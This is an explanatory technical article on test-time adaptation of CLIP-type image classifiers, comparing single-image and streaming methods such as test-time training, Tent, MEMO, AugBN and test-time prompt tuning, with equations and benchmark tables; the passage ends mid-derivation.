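# Test-time adaptation of CLIP-type models to a single image, and how it differs from adaptation to a stream

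## How CLIP classifies an image and why it needs adapting

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a vision-language model, a neural network trained on images paired with text. It can sort pictures into categories that the user names in ordinary words, but it makes more errors when the pictures differ from those it was trained on. Test-time adaptation is one response to this problem. It changes the trained model or its prediction during use, using only unlabelled test data. Some methods adapt to a single image and then discard every change (single-instance adaptation), while others let what they learned from earlier test images affect later predictions (streaming adaptation). Newer models work on the same principle, but Dong, Sheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* that CLIP was still the most widely used model in this research.

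### From similarities to probabilities

CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, which produce vectors with the same number of dimensions in a shared feature space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both encoders together on 400 million image-text pairs. Within each batch, training raised the cosine similarity between each image and its own text and lowered it between that image and the other texts. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it doesn't depend on their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

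Classification needs no further training. The user supplies a list of K class names and puts each into a template, usually "a photo of a [class]". The text encoder turns the K sentences into K vectors, $t_1, \dots, t_K$, and the image encoder turns the picture x into a vector v. CLIP then gives class i the probability

$$p(y_i \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\cos(v, t_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(\cos(v, t_j)/\tau)}$$

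and answers with the most probable class. The text vectors depend on the names and the template alone, so one computation of them serves every image. (A method that changes the template for each image loses this saving.)

The formula is a softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The temperature τ sets how strongly those numbers favor the highest scores. CLIP learned its temperature during training, and Radford and colleagues capped the multiplier, 1/τ, at 100. The documentation for OpenAI's *CLIP* code describes the model's scores as cosine similarities times 100, which means τ = 0.01. *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models* (Shu, Nie and colleagues, 2022) multiplies by the temperature where most other papers divide by it, but the difference is only in notation.

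A multiplier of 100 has a large effect. Take a picture of a dog whose cosine similarities with three class sentences are 0.27, 0.25 and 0.22:

| Class | Cosine similarity | Probability if τ = 1 | Probability if τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.27 | 34.1% | 87.6% |
| cat | 0.25 | 33.4% | 11.8% |
| car | 0.22 | 32.4% | 0.6% |

With τ = 1 the three classes are practically tied. At CLIP's actual temperature, every extra 0.01 of similarity multiplies a class's odds against another by e, about 2.7, so a lead of 0.02 gives odds of more than seven to one. In OpenAI's demonstration, CLIP receives a diagram and the texts "a diagram", "a dog" and "a cat", and it returns probabilities of 0.993, 0.004 and 0.003. These probabilities imply that "a diagram" was ahead of "a dog" by only about 0.055 in cosine similarity.

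The same steepness means that a small change in similarity can change the answer. If a tighter crop of the dog picture lowered its similarity with "dog" from 0.27 to 0.25 and left the other similarities unchanged, dog and cat would each get 48.8%. Small changes in wording matter for the same reason. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet by using the template "A photo of a [label]." instead of the bare class name. *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports a gain of more than five points on Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, from adding the word "a" before the class name.

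### Distribution shift and the test sets

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. It can arise naturally, when the photographs come from another source or the objects appear as drawings, or researchers can create it by damaging images. Researchers test almost every method for adapting CLIP on the same collection of test sets, which covers both kinds of shift.

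The reference point is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes with 50,000 test images. Four variants use its class names with different pictures.

ImageNet-V2 has the mildest shift. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as possible. Classifiers trained on ImageNet lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on them. Recht and colleagues traced the loss to slightly harder images, since they could recover the old accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidates. The line they fitted to their classifiers' results predicts about 54% on the new set for a model with CLIP's ImageNet accuracy of 66.7%, but CLIP, used as released, gets 60.9%.

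ImageNet-A was built to be hard for image classifiers. In *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues downloaded photographs for 200 of ImageNet's classes and ran ten crops of each through ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. They discarded a photograph if the classifier got any crop right or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 passed this filter, and 80 remained after further selection by machine and by hand. The photographs are unaltered, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate human accuracy on them at about 90%.

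ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch change the style of the picture. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) introduced ImageNet-R, 30,000 artistic renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, gathered with searches such as "lighthouse cartoon" and checked by paid annotators. ImageNet-Sketch holds black-and-white sketches of all 1,000 classes.

ImageNet-C applies 15 types of artificial corruption (noise, blur, weather effects, digital artefacts) to the ImageNet test images, each at five levels of severity. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) cites an error rate for classifiers of that period that rises from 22% on clean images to 64% on corrupted ones.

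Ten further datasets change the classes CLIP has to tell apart more than they change how the pictures look. The new classes are often narrow or technical, such as species of flower, models of aircraft, or types of land seen from a satellite.

The table gives the accuracy of zero-shot CLIP, that is, CLIP as released, with a fixed template and no adaptation. The version is ViT-B/16, whose image encoder is a mid-sized transformer that reads the picture in patches of 16 by 16 pixels; most papers quote it. Shu and colleagues measured all the accuracies except the one for ImageNet-C, which comes from Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*

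| Test set | Content | Classes | Test images | Zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | photographs of objects and animals | 1,000 | 50,000 | 66.7% |
| ImageNet-V2 | new photographs, same procedure | 1,000 | 10,000 | 60.9% |
| ImageNet-A | photographs that fool ResNet-50 | 200 | 7,500 | 47.9% |
| ImageNet-R | paintings, cartoons, sculptures | 200 | 30,000 | 74.0% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | sketches | 1,000 | 50,889 | 46.1% |
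| ImageNet-C | corrupted ImageNet images | 1,000 | 75 altered versions of the set | 25.5% |
| Caltech101 | general objects | 100 | 2,465 | 93.4% |
| OxfordPets | breeds of cat and dog | 37 | 3,669 | 88.3% |
| Food101 | dishes | 101 | 30,300 | 83.7% |
| Flowers102 | species of flower | 102 | 2,463 | 67.4% |
| StanfordCars | models of car | 196 | 8,041 | 65.5% |
| UCF101 | human actions, one video frame each | 101 | 3,783 | 65.1% |
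| SUN397 | scenes | 397 | 19,850 | 62.6% |
| DTD | textures | 47 | 1,692 | 44.3% |
| EuroSAT | satellite images | 10 | 8,100 | 42.0% |
| FGVCAircraft | models of aircraft | 100 | 3,333 | 23.7% |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the datasets have different numbers of classes. CLIP scores higher on the artworks of ImageNet-R than on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but it chooses among 200 classes on ImageNet-R and 1,000 on ImageNet. On EuroSAT it has only ten classes and still misclassifies more than half of the images. Some of the errors come from the wording of the template rather than from CLIP's vision. The ten lower rows all use "a photo of a [class]", which is an odd description of a texture or a satellite image. When Shu and colleagues used 80 hand-written templates together, accuracy rose from 42.0% to 50.4% on EuroSAT and from 66.7% to 68.3% on ImageNet.

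Huang and colleagues remeasured the baseline on the five ImageNet sets four years later, using their own code, and got results within a few hundredths of a point of these figures. Random variation in which images make up a test set is a bigger concern. Recht and colleagues put the 95% margin for a set of 10,000 images at about one point either way, and several of the sets above are much smaller. Two methods run on the same images can be compared more precisely than that, but a gain of half a point on Flowers102 means classifying only a dozen more images correctly.

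### Learning the prompt from labelled images

Since the wording of the prompt matters so much, it could be learned from data. The prompt is the text before each class name. The text encoder represents each word as a vector of 512 numbers, and these vectors need not correspond to real words. CoOp (Context Optimization), a method by Zhou and colleagues, therefore replaces "a photo of a" with a few learnable vectors shared by all classes. It adjusts them on a handful of labelled images per class so that the correct class becomes more probable. CLIP itself stays fixed, and the gradient passes back through the text encoder to update only the prompt. Training four such vectors (2,048 numbers in all) on 16 images per class raises CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 66.7% to 71.5%.

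CoOp does worse than hand-written prompts on classes that its training images did not cover. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, split the classes of ImageNet and the ten other datasets in half, trained CoOp on one half and tested it on each half separately. On the classes it had trained on, CoOp averaged 82.7% accuracy, against 69.3% for hand-written prompts. On the new classes it averaged 63.2%, against 74.2% for hand-written prompts. CoOp overfits because training adjusts its vectors to separate the training classes and does not penalize lower accuracy on others, whereas a hand-written template is not fitted to any particular set of classes.

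Prompts trained on one dataset have the same difficulty when used on another. In the comparison by Shu and colleagues, a CoOp prompt trained on ImageNet scored 18.5% on aircraft, five points below the fixed template, and 41.9% on textures, two points below. It did better than the template on pets and satellite images, and over the ten datasets it averaged 63.9% against 63.6%, a small gain given that it was trained on 16,000 labelled images. Prompts trained on a narrow dataset transfer much worse. With the smaller ResNet-50 version of CLIP, a prompt trained on textures cut accuracy on flowers from 61.8% to 33.4%.

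Zhou and colleagues addressed this with CoCoOp (Conditional Context Optimization), in which the prompt depends on the image. A small network takes the image vector and produces another vector, which CoCoOp adds to each of the learned ones. This brought accuracy on new classes back up to 71.7%, but lowered accuracy on the trained classes by about two points. The added parameters do not explain the improvement, since on ImageNet a CoOp prompt enlarged to nearly as many parameters did worse on new classes than the short one. CoCoOp was still less accurate than the hand-written prompts on new classes in seven of the eleven datasets. It also has to run the text encoder again for every image, and its network still learns from labelled examples.

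### One image and no labels

Test-time adaptation has no labelled examples and no access to CLIP's training data. In its single-instance form, it has only one image and a list of class names. It must classify the image without waiting for more of the same kind, which would help estimate how the current conditions differ from those of training. It also cannot try several settings and keep the best, because it has no label to check the answers against. It must therefore rely on CLIP's own predictions for that one image.

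One property of a prediction that anyone can compute without a label is its entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and reaches its maximum, log K, when all K classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the dog picture above has an entropy of 0.40, against a maximum of 1.10 for three classes. The crop that left dog and cat tied would raise it to 0.79. Low entropy means that a prediction is confident, but not that it is correct. Hendrycks and colleagues point out in *AugMix* that neural networks are already overconfident and become more so under distribution shift. Halving the temperature also lowers the entropy of a single prediction without changing the predicted class. Entropy is more informative when there are several predictions for the same picture, which may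 or may not agree.

This is the reason for making views, which are altered copies of the test image that should still show the same thing. The simplest method is the random resized crop, which cuts out a rectangle of random size and position and scales it to the encoder's input size. Shu and colleagues make 63 of these crops and add the original image, for 64 views. One crop may zoom in on the object and remove a distracting background, while another may miss the object altogether.

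AugMix distorts the picture and mixes the results. Hendrycks and colleagues designed it for training classifiers, and it works in three steps. It first builds three chains, each of one to three operations drawn at random from a list that includes rotating, shifting and reducing the number of colour levels. It applies each chain to the original image and blends the three results pixel by pixel, with random weights $w_1, w_2, w_3$ that add up to one. Finally it blends that mixture with the original, in a random proportion m:

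$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{k=1}^{3} w_k\,\text{chain}_k(x)$$

The last step keeps the view from differing too much from the original image. Hendrycks and colleagues also left out every operation that resembles a corruption in ImageNet-C, so that AugMix would not train a model on the corruptions used to test it.

Shu and colleagues used crops for the ImageNet family and AugMix, which alters images more strongly, for the ten other datasets. AugMix has been widely used since, but the choice deserves more scrutiny because Huang and colleagues found that AugMix does not always do better than simple random crops.

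## 2019–2021: Adapting an image classifier to one test image or to a stream

The choice between adapting to one image and adapting to a stream arose before CLIP, in work on ordinary image classifiers, which can only choose among the classes in their training data. Methods for CLIP later reused much of that work.

### Test-time training

A test image has no class label, but it is easy to create a self-supervised task for it, meaning one whose labels come from the data itself. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2020) rotated the image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and had the network predict the angle.

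The network has a shared lower part with parameters $\theta_e$, which extracts features, and two branches on top of it. One branch predicts the class (parameters $\theta_m$) and the other predicts the angle (parameters $\theta_s$). Ordinary training on labelled images fits all three together. When a test image x arrives, only the error on the angle task, $l_s$, is computable, and the method reduces it by adjusting the shared part:

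$$\theta_e(x) = \arg\min_{\theta_e}\; l_s(x;\, \theta_s, \theta_e)$$

The unchanged class branch then classifies the image from the new features. The minimization is approximate and consists of ten gradient steps (small parameter changes in the direction that reduces the error fastest), each on a new batch of random crops and mirror images of x.

Sun and colleagues proved, for a simplified class of models, that a small training step on the rotation task also reduces the classification error if the gradients of the two tasks point in sufficiently similar directions. Across 75 sets of corrupted images, the similarity of the gradients correlated at 0.93 with the improvement they measured. Nobody can check this condition at test time, because the gradient of the classification error depends on the missing label. The condition can also fail. A photograph of an airplane against the sky often gives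 no clue to which way is up, and test-time training did not improve accuracy on airplanes in video frames. In *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022), Gandelsman, Sun and colleagues found that the rotation task reduced accuracy on classes that photographers usually shoot from above, such as frogs and lizards.

Sun and colleagues tested two versions. The standard version discards $\theta_e(x)$ after classifying x and returns to the original parameters for the next image. The online version keeps the updated parameters for the next image and takes one gradient step per image instead of ten. It assumes that the test images share one distribution shift, or that the shift changes smoothly.

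The table compares both with two networks that do not adapt. CIFAR-10 is a set of very small photographs in ten classes. CIFAR-10-C applies to them the same 15 types of corruption that ImageNet-C applies to ImageNet. The figures for corrupted images are averages over the 15 types at the highest severity.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on classes only, no adaptation | 91.1% | 65.4% | 68.9% | 13.4% |
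| Trained on classes and angles, no adaptation | 91.9% | 66.7% | 69.1% | 14.4% |
| Adapted, reset after each image | 92.1% | 69.0% | 69.0% | 16.4% |
| Adapted, never reset | 91.8% | 79.6% | 68.8% | 33.7% |

On corrupted images, adapting to each image separately gained about two points over the jointly trained network. The online version, which never resets the network between images, gained 13 points on CIFAR-10-C and 19 on ImageNet-C. But the test conditions suited the online version very well, because each stream contained a single type of corruption at a single severity, in shuffled order, so every image carried information about all the later ones. On ImageNet-C, accuracy was still rising near the end of the 50,000 images. On video frames, which have no artificial corruption in common, the two versions performed similarly. Accuracy was 63.8% with resets and 64.3% without, compared with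 63.5% for the jointly trained network.

The gain with resets is small partly because of the rotation task. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced it with a harder one, in which the network reconstructs the rest of an image from a quarter of its patches. Even with a reset after every image, their average accuracy on the most severe ImageNet-C corruptions rose from 32.1% to 43.3%. Their network was much larger, so the two gains are not directly comparable, but one image evidently holds more usable information than the rotation task extracts.

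Both methods need a second branch for the self-supervised task, and Sun and colleagues had to change the original training to get one. Someone who downloads a finished classifier usually has neither the branch nor the training data.

### Minimizing entropy over a batch

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) removed that requirement in *Tent*, which adapts an already trained classifier by lowering the entropy of its own predictions, averaged over a batch of test images. They chose entropy because it tracks error. On corrupted images from the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, predictions with lower entropy were more often right, and stronger corruption produced higher entropy.

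Tent changes only the network's normalization layers. Such a layer standardizes each channel of the features and then rescales it:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}, \qquad x' = \gamma \bar{x} + \beta$$

Normally the mean μ and standard deviation σ come from the training data. Tent computes them from the current test batch instead, and adjusts γ and β by gradient steps on the entropy. γ and β make up less than 1% of the parameters. When Wang and colleagues let Tent update the whole network, it never did better than no adaptation.

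With batches of 64 images and no resets, Tent reached an error rate of 44.0% on ImageNet-C, averaged over all severities. Recomputing μ and σ without the entropy step gave 49.9%, and the best method for training a robust network in advance gave 50.2%. But Tent brought no improvement on ImageNet-V2, and it raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8% when a classifier trained on handwritten digits was tested on house numbers.

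Wang and colleagues concede that Tent "cannot update episodically on one point at a time". The reason is that the entropy of a single prediction has a trivial minimum, which puts all the probability on the class that is already in front. The dog picture of the previous section (dog 87.6%, cat 11.8%, car 0.6%, entropy H = 0.40) shows this. If the three scores inside the softmax are free to move, a gradient step that lowers the entropy changes the score of class i in proportion to

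$$p_i\,(\log p_i + H)$$

which is +0.23 for dog, −0.21 for cat and −0.03 for car. This quantity is always largest for the leading class, so the step increases its lead and leaves the answer alone. If the picture really showed a cat, the classifier would only become more confident in its mistake. In a real network the scores do not move quite so freely, and an answer may occasionally flip, but nothing in the objective makes a correct flip more likely than a wrong one.

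A batch makes this shortcut harder. The same γ and β apply to all 64 images, so the adjustment has to make many different predictions more confident at once, and it is more likely to compensate for something the images have in common, such as noise. Tent does work on a single image in segmentation, where the network classifies every pixel and one image therefore supplies thousands of predictions with shared parameters. Wang and colleagues adapted a segmentation network to street scenes one image at a time and raised the overlap between predicted and true regions from 28.8% to 36.4%, slightly above the 35.8% they got by adapting to the whole test set.

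### Marginal entropy

For classification, the missing predictions can come from altered copies of the image. This is the idea of MEMO, short for marginal entropy minimization with one test point. Zhang, Levine and Finn (2021), in *MEMO*, described a procedure that works on any classifier with adjustable parameters θ:

1. Make B views of the test image x with random alterations. Zhang and colleagues used AugMix.
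2. Run the classifier on every view and average the B predicted distributions.
3. Compute the entropy of this average and take one gradient step on all of θ to lower it.
4. Classify the original image with the new parameters, then restore the old ones.

The averaged distribution and the objective are

$$\bar{p}_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_\theta(y \mid \tilde{x}_i), \qquad \ell(\theta; x) = H\big(\bar{p}_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

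where $\tilde{x}_i$ is the i-th view. The statistical name for such an average is the marginal distribution, hence marginal entropy. Mean entropy, which Tent minimizes over a batch, takes the two operations in the opposite order: it computes the entropy of each prediction first and averages the results. Two views and two classes are enough to show the difference:

| First view | Second view | Average prediction | Marginal entropy | Mean entropy |
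|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog 100% | cat 100% | dog 50%, cat 50% | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0 |
| dog 50%, cat 50% | dog 50%, cat 50% | dog 50%, cat 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| dog 100% | dog 100% | dog 100% | 0 | 0 |

In the first row each view gives a completely confident prediction, and the two predictions contradict each other. Mean entropy is already at its minimum there, so minimizing it would leave the contradiction in place. Marginal entropy is at its highest value for two classes. It falls to zero only when every view gives the same class with full confidence. In general,

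$$H(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} H(p_i) + \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \mathrm{KL}(p_i \,\|\, \bar{p})$$

The first term on the right is the mean entropy. The second is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each prediction and the mean prediction, which measures how much the views disagree. The second term accounts for all of the 0.69 in the first row of the table.

The disagreement term allows MEMO to correct a wrong answer. Suppose the classifier labels two views dog and a third cat, each with near certainty. The average prediction is about two thirds dog, with a marginal entropy of 0.64, and MEMO lowers this entropy by moving the third view's prediction toward dog. If the classifier also labeled the original image cat, the same change in the parameters may switch that label to dog. But the majority of the views can be wrong, and MEMO can then change a correct answer to a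 wrong one.

Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing MEMO's marginal entropy with mean entropy, and the results differed little. With RVT, a small transformer designed for robustness, the error on ImageNet-R was 43.8% with marginal entropy and 44.2% with mean entropy, against 52.3% without adaptation. On ImageNet-A, mean entropy was better by 0.1 points. A third objective, the cross-entropy between pairs of views, did somewhat worse than marginal entropy on the CIFAR sets. Zhang and colleagues meant it to encourage agreement without confidence, but it encourages both, because the cross-entropy of two identical predictions is their entropy, which falls as they become more confident. On this evidence, marginal entropy is slightly better, and most of the gain comes from something the objectives have in common.

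### MEMO against plain averaging

The average in step 2 can be used as the final prediction. Zhang and colleagues included this option in their comparison, and it is the proper baseline for MEMO because it uses the same kind of views without changing the classifier.

A second baseline is necessary because MEMO, as they tested it, usually included another change. Following a proposal by Schneider and colleagues from 2020, it mixed the statistics that the normalization layers had stored in training with those of the test image:

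$$\mu = \lambda\,\mu_{\text{train}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mu_{\text{test}}$$

and likewise for the variance, with λ = 16/17. The table shows error rates, so lower is better. For ImageNet-C the figure is the mean corruption error, which scales the error on each corruption by that of an older reference network.

| Test set | Classifier | No adaptation | Averaged views | Mixed statistics only | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
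| ImageNet-C | ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 77.9 | 71.4 | 69.9 |
| ImageNet-C | RVT | 49.4 | 53.0 | 48.0 | 40.6 |
| ImageNet-R | ResNet-50 | 63.9 | 61.3 | 61.1 | 58.8 |
| ImageNet-R | RVT | 52.3 | 49.0 | 51.1 | 43.8 |
| ImageNet-A | ResNet-50 | 100.0 | 98.4 | 99.4 | 99.1 |
| ImageNet-A | RVT | 73.9 | 68.9 | 74.4 | 69.8 |
| ImageNet-A | ResNeXt-101 | 90.0 | 83.2 | 88.8 | 84.3 |
| ImageNet-A | ResNeXt-101, pre-trained on Instagram images | 54.9 | 49.1 | 58.9 | 43.2 |

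MEMO clearly beats averaging on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. On corrupted images, averaging is worse than doing nothing, probably because AugMix further distorts images that are already degraded, whereas MEMO makes its final prediction on the test image without augmentation. With ResNet-50, however, the mixed statistics account for 5.3 of MEMO's 6.8-point gain on ImageNet-C, compared with 1.4 of 8.8 points with RVT.

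Zhang and colleagues also tested six classifiers on ImageNet-A, including two further ResNet-50 models trained for robustness, but there plain averaging had lower error than MEMO with four of the six. The largest difference was in MEMO's favor. With the network pre-trained on billions of Instagram images, its error was almost six points lower than that of averaging. MEMO was used here without the mixed statistics, which harm this network's performance. Zhang and colleagues suggested that MEMO might combine well with large-scale pre-training, though one network is weak evidence for this. Later studies of CLIP examined again what the gradient step adds.

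MEMO is slow. With 64 views on a ResNet-50, it took 0.97 seconds per image and averaging took 0.77, compared with 0.025 for mixing the statistics alone. Most of that time was spent generating the views one after another. With four views, MEMO took 0.10 seconds and still achieved a considerable part of the gain.

### Normalization from one image

Mixing the statistics takes little compute, and in *SITA*, Khurana, Paul and colleagues (2021) studied how well it works without any gradient step. SITA stands for single image test-time adaptation, their name for the single-instance setting. They chose this setting partly because a service that waits for a full batch delays its answers, and because a batch may combine pictures from several users.

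The mean and variance of one image are unreliable estimates of the mean and variance across similar images. Khurana and colleagues therefore computed these statistics over the image and altered copies of it (rotated, flipped or with changed colours), giving half the weight to the original and dividing the other half among the copies. Their method, AugBN, mixes the result with the training statistics as in the formula above, and takes one forward pass through the network.

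The right λ depends on the image, and there are no labels with which to choose it. A variant of AugBN tries eight values, keeps the three whose predictions have the lowest entropy and lets them vote. Khurana and colleagues gave every method one image at a time and reset it afterwards. These are their accuracies at the highest severity:

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 61.4% | 20.5% |
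| Statistics of the test image only | 55.8% | 0.3% |
| Tent | 55.9% | 0.3% |
| Mixed statistics, no copies | 65.1% | 24.5% |
| AugBN, fixed λ | 71.8% | 25.0% |
| AugBN, λ chosen by entropy | 73.1% | 25.5% |

Tent collapses on a single image because it replaces the training statistics with those of that image. This replacement does the same damage without the entropy steps, and minimizing the entropy of a single prediction then adds at most 0.1 points, as expected from the argument about the trivial minimum. The copies help a good deal on CIFAR-10-C and very little on ImageNet-C. The approach also needs layers that store statistics from training. The transformer versions of CLIP have no such layers, since they normalize each input by its own statistics.

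### A formal distinction

These methods differ in many ways, but one question divides them cleanly: does anything remain after an image? Let $\phi_t$ be the adjustable parameters and $s_t$ whatever the method stores outside the network, such as saved features or running averages, both at the moment when image $x_t$ arrives. In notation close to that of Huang and colleagues, the method adapts with a rule A and predicts with a rule g:

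$$(\phi'_t, s'_t) = A(\phi_t, s_t, x_t), \qquad \hat{y}_t = g(\phi'_t, s'_t, x_t)$$

In single-instance adaptation, the next image starts from the original values:

$$\phi_{t+1} = \phi_0, \qquad s_{t+1} = s_0$$

In streaming adaptation, at least part of what the method has learned carries over. In the simplest case,

$$\phi_{t+1} = \phi'_t, \qquad s_{t+1} = s'_t$$

A single-instance prediction depends only on the current image $x_t$, apart from the random choice of views, while a streaming prediction can depend on every image from $x_1$ to $x_t$. A method is therefore a streaming method if replacing the earlier images can change its answer for the current one.

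A method can estimate a corruption far more precisely from a stream than from one image. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, Tent lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 64.7 when they reset the model after every batch of 64 images, and to 54.4 when they never reset it. MEMO, which adapts to one image at a time, reached 69.9.

That advantage holds only if later images resemble earlier ones. On ImageNet-A, whose photographs share no common defect, Tent without resets raised the error of RVT from 73.9% to 82.1%. Khurana and colleagues report that the accuracy of online adaptation with large batches on CIFAR-10-C fell from 81.2% to 67.6% when they mixed the 15 corruption types in one stream instead of presenting them one at a time. AugBN's accuracy is 73.1% regardless of the mixture, which is lower than online adaptation when the types are separate and higher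 when they are mixed. Single-instance methods assume nothing about later images, as Gandelsman and colleagues point out for their own method.

For the same reason, a streaming method's accuracy depends on the order of the test images, so a reported accuracy applies to one sequence or to an average over several. A single-instance method's accuracy depends on the set of images but not on their order. Sun and colleagues shuffled the test images to avoid order effects, and Wang and colleagues used the same shuffled order for every method they compared.

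Errors also spread differently. These methods learn from the classifier's own predictions, some of which are wrong. A bad update can make only one answer wrong if it is discarded after that image, but if it is kept, it affects the predictions that guide the next update. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) calls this error accumulation. Zhang and colleagues saw an extreme case when they ran MEMO without resets in preliminary experiments. The classifier tended to end up giving every image the same label with complete confidence. CLIP's prompts can also collapse if nothing resets them. One countermeasure is to learn only from reliable images, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes several methods that skip an update when the prediction's entropy is above a threshold.

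In a deployed service, single-instance predictions are independent, so a hundred machines can process a hundred images in any order, and an engineer can reproduce a disputed answer from the image, the original model and the random seed. A streaming method has to process its images in sequence or let each machine build up its own history, and reproducing an answer requires the saved state from that moment. That state, whether slightly altered parameters or stored image features, comes from earlier users' images, so one person's data can influence another person's result. A single-instance method retains nothing from an image after the prediction unless the operator keeps the image for some other purpose.

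### Conflicting terms

Many papers call the two settings "episodic" and "online", but they do not agree on what these words mean. In *The Illusion of Progress?*, Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) call adaptation episodic if it uses a single test sample and online if it uses earlier batches, which matches the distinction above. They run all their online methods with a batch size of one. This is still adaptation to a stream, because the methods see one image at a time but use what they learned from earlier ones.

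In their survey, Dong and colleagues define episodic adaptation as adaptation to a single batch of test data. Under that definition, Tent is episodic if it resets after every batch of 64 images, and Zhang and colleagues use the word this way in their comparison. Each prediction then depends on the other 63 images in the batch but not on earlier batches, so this version of Tent fits neither of the two definitions used here.

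"Online" can also simply mean that adaptation takes place while the model is in use. Han and Hwang (2025), in *D-TPT*, describe the tuning of CLIP's prompt as online and then reset the model after every sample, which makes it single-instance adaptation. What a method keeps is a safer guide than its label:

| Method | Images per adaptation | What carries over | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time training, standard | 1 | nothing | single-instance |
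| Test-time training, online | 1 | shared layers of the network | streaming |
| Tent, default | 64 on ImageNet | γ and β | streaming |
| Tent, reset after each batch | 64 | nothing | neither |
| MEMO | 1 | nothing | single-instance |
| AugBN | 1 | nothing | single-instance |

Huang and colleagues argue that sorting methods into episodic and online hides the more important question of what a method updates. Their example is a method that tunes a prompt for each image and also builds up a memory across the stream. They propose three groups instead: methods that change parameters, methods that update an external memory but not the parameters, and methods that change neither and only refine the prediction from the current image.

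The objection is partly right. MEMO and AugBN are both single-instance methods, but MEMO changes every weight in the network by gradient descent while AugBN only recomputes averages, so they need very different amounts of computation. But the three groups do not replace the older division, because they don't specify whether the first kind of method resets its parameters. The standard and online versions of test-time training would fall into the same group, even though they differ by 17 points on ImageNet-C. The mixed example is a streaming method if its memory carries over from one image to the next and affects later answers, however often it resets the prompt.

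## 2022: Tuning CLIP's text prompt on augmented views of one image

By 2022, CoOp could tune CLIP's prompt using labelled images, and MEMO could adapt a classifier to one unlabelled image by changing all of the classifier's weights. Shu and colleagues combined the two ideas in test-time prompt tuning (TPT). Like MEMO, TPT minimizes the marginal entropy over augmented views of the image, but it changes only the prompt and first discards the views for which CLIP's predictions are least confident. *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* (Sukumar and Thayasiyam, 2026) traces the setup of several later methods back to TPT.

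### The procedure

For each test image, TPT takes six steps:

1. Make 63 random resized crops and add the original image, for 64 views.
2. Classify every view with the prompt "a photo of a" and compute the entropy of each prediction.
3. Keep the 10% of views with the lowest entropy.
4. Average the predictions for these views and compute the entropy of the average.
5. Take one gradient step on the four prompt vectors to lower that entropy, with the AdamW optimizer and a learning rate of 0.005.
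6. Classify the original image with the new prompt, then restore the old one.

Step 3, confidence selection, keeps the 10% of the 64 views with the lowest entropy. Ten percent of 64 is 6.4, and *When Prompts Ignore Structure* (2026), a later method with the same selection rule, rounds such numbers down, which would leave six views. The cutoff is set separately for each image, so TPT keeps the same number of views even if CLIP is unsure about all of them. TPT applies the same cutoff to the original image and leaves it out of the tuning if its entropy is too high, even though this is the image it finally classifies.

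Step 6 makes TPT a single-instance method. When Huang and colleagues removed the reset, accuracy fell to about 3%.

Let u stand for the 2,048 numbers in the four prompt vectors, S for the set of kept views, and $p_{ic}$ for the probability that CLIP gives class c on view i. The loss is

$$L(u) = -\sum_{c=1}^{K} \bar{p}_c \log \bar{p}_c, \qquad \bar{p}_c = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} p_{ic}(u)$$

Shu and colleagues describe the loss as a way to make predictions consistent across views. They plotted the predictions for all 64 views of several pictures before and after the step, and the predictions became more consistent. But marginal entropy can also fall because each view becomes more confident. Sukumar and Thayasiyam constructed a case with three views and four classes in which a gradient step lowers the marginal entropy but slightly increases the disagreement between views.

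### How the gradient reaches the prompt

As in CoOp, both encoders stay fixed, and the gradient passes back through the text encoder to reach the prompt.

The forward computation runs from the prompt to the text vectors $t_c$, then to the scores, the probabilities, their average and its entropy. If all vectors have length one, the score of class c on view i is

$$z_{ic} = \frac{v_i \cdot t_c(u)}{\tau}$$

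with τ = 0.01. The image vectors $v_i$ don't depend on the prompt. TPT can compute them once and treat them as constants.

The backward computation starts with the scores. Sukumar and Thayasiyam derived the exact derivative, here with the sign reversed so that a positive value means that raising the score would lower the loss:

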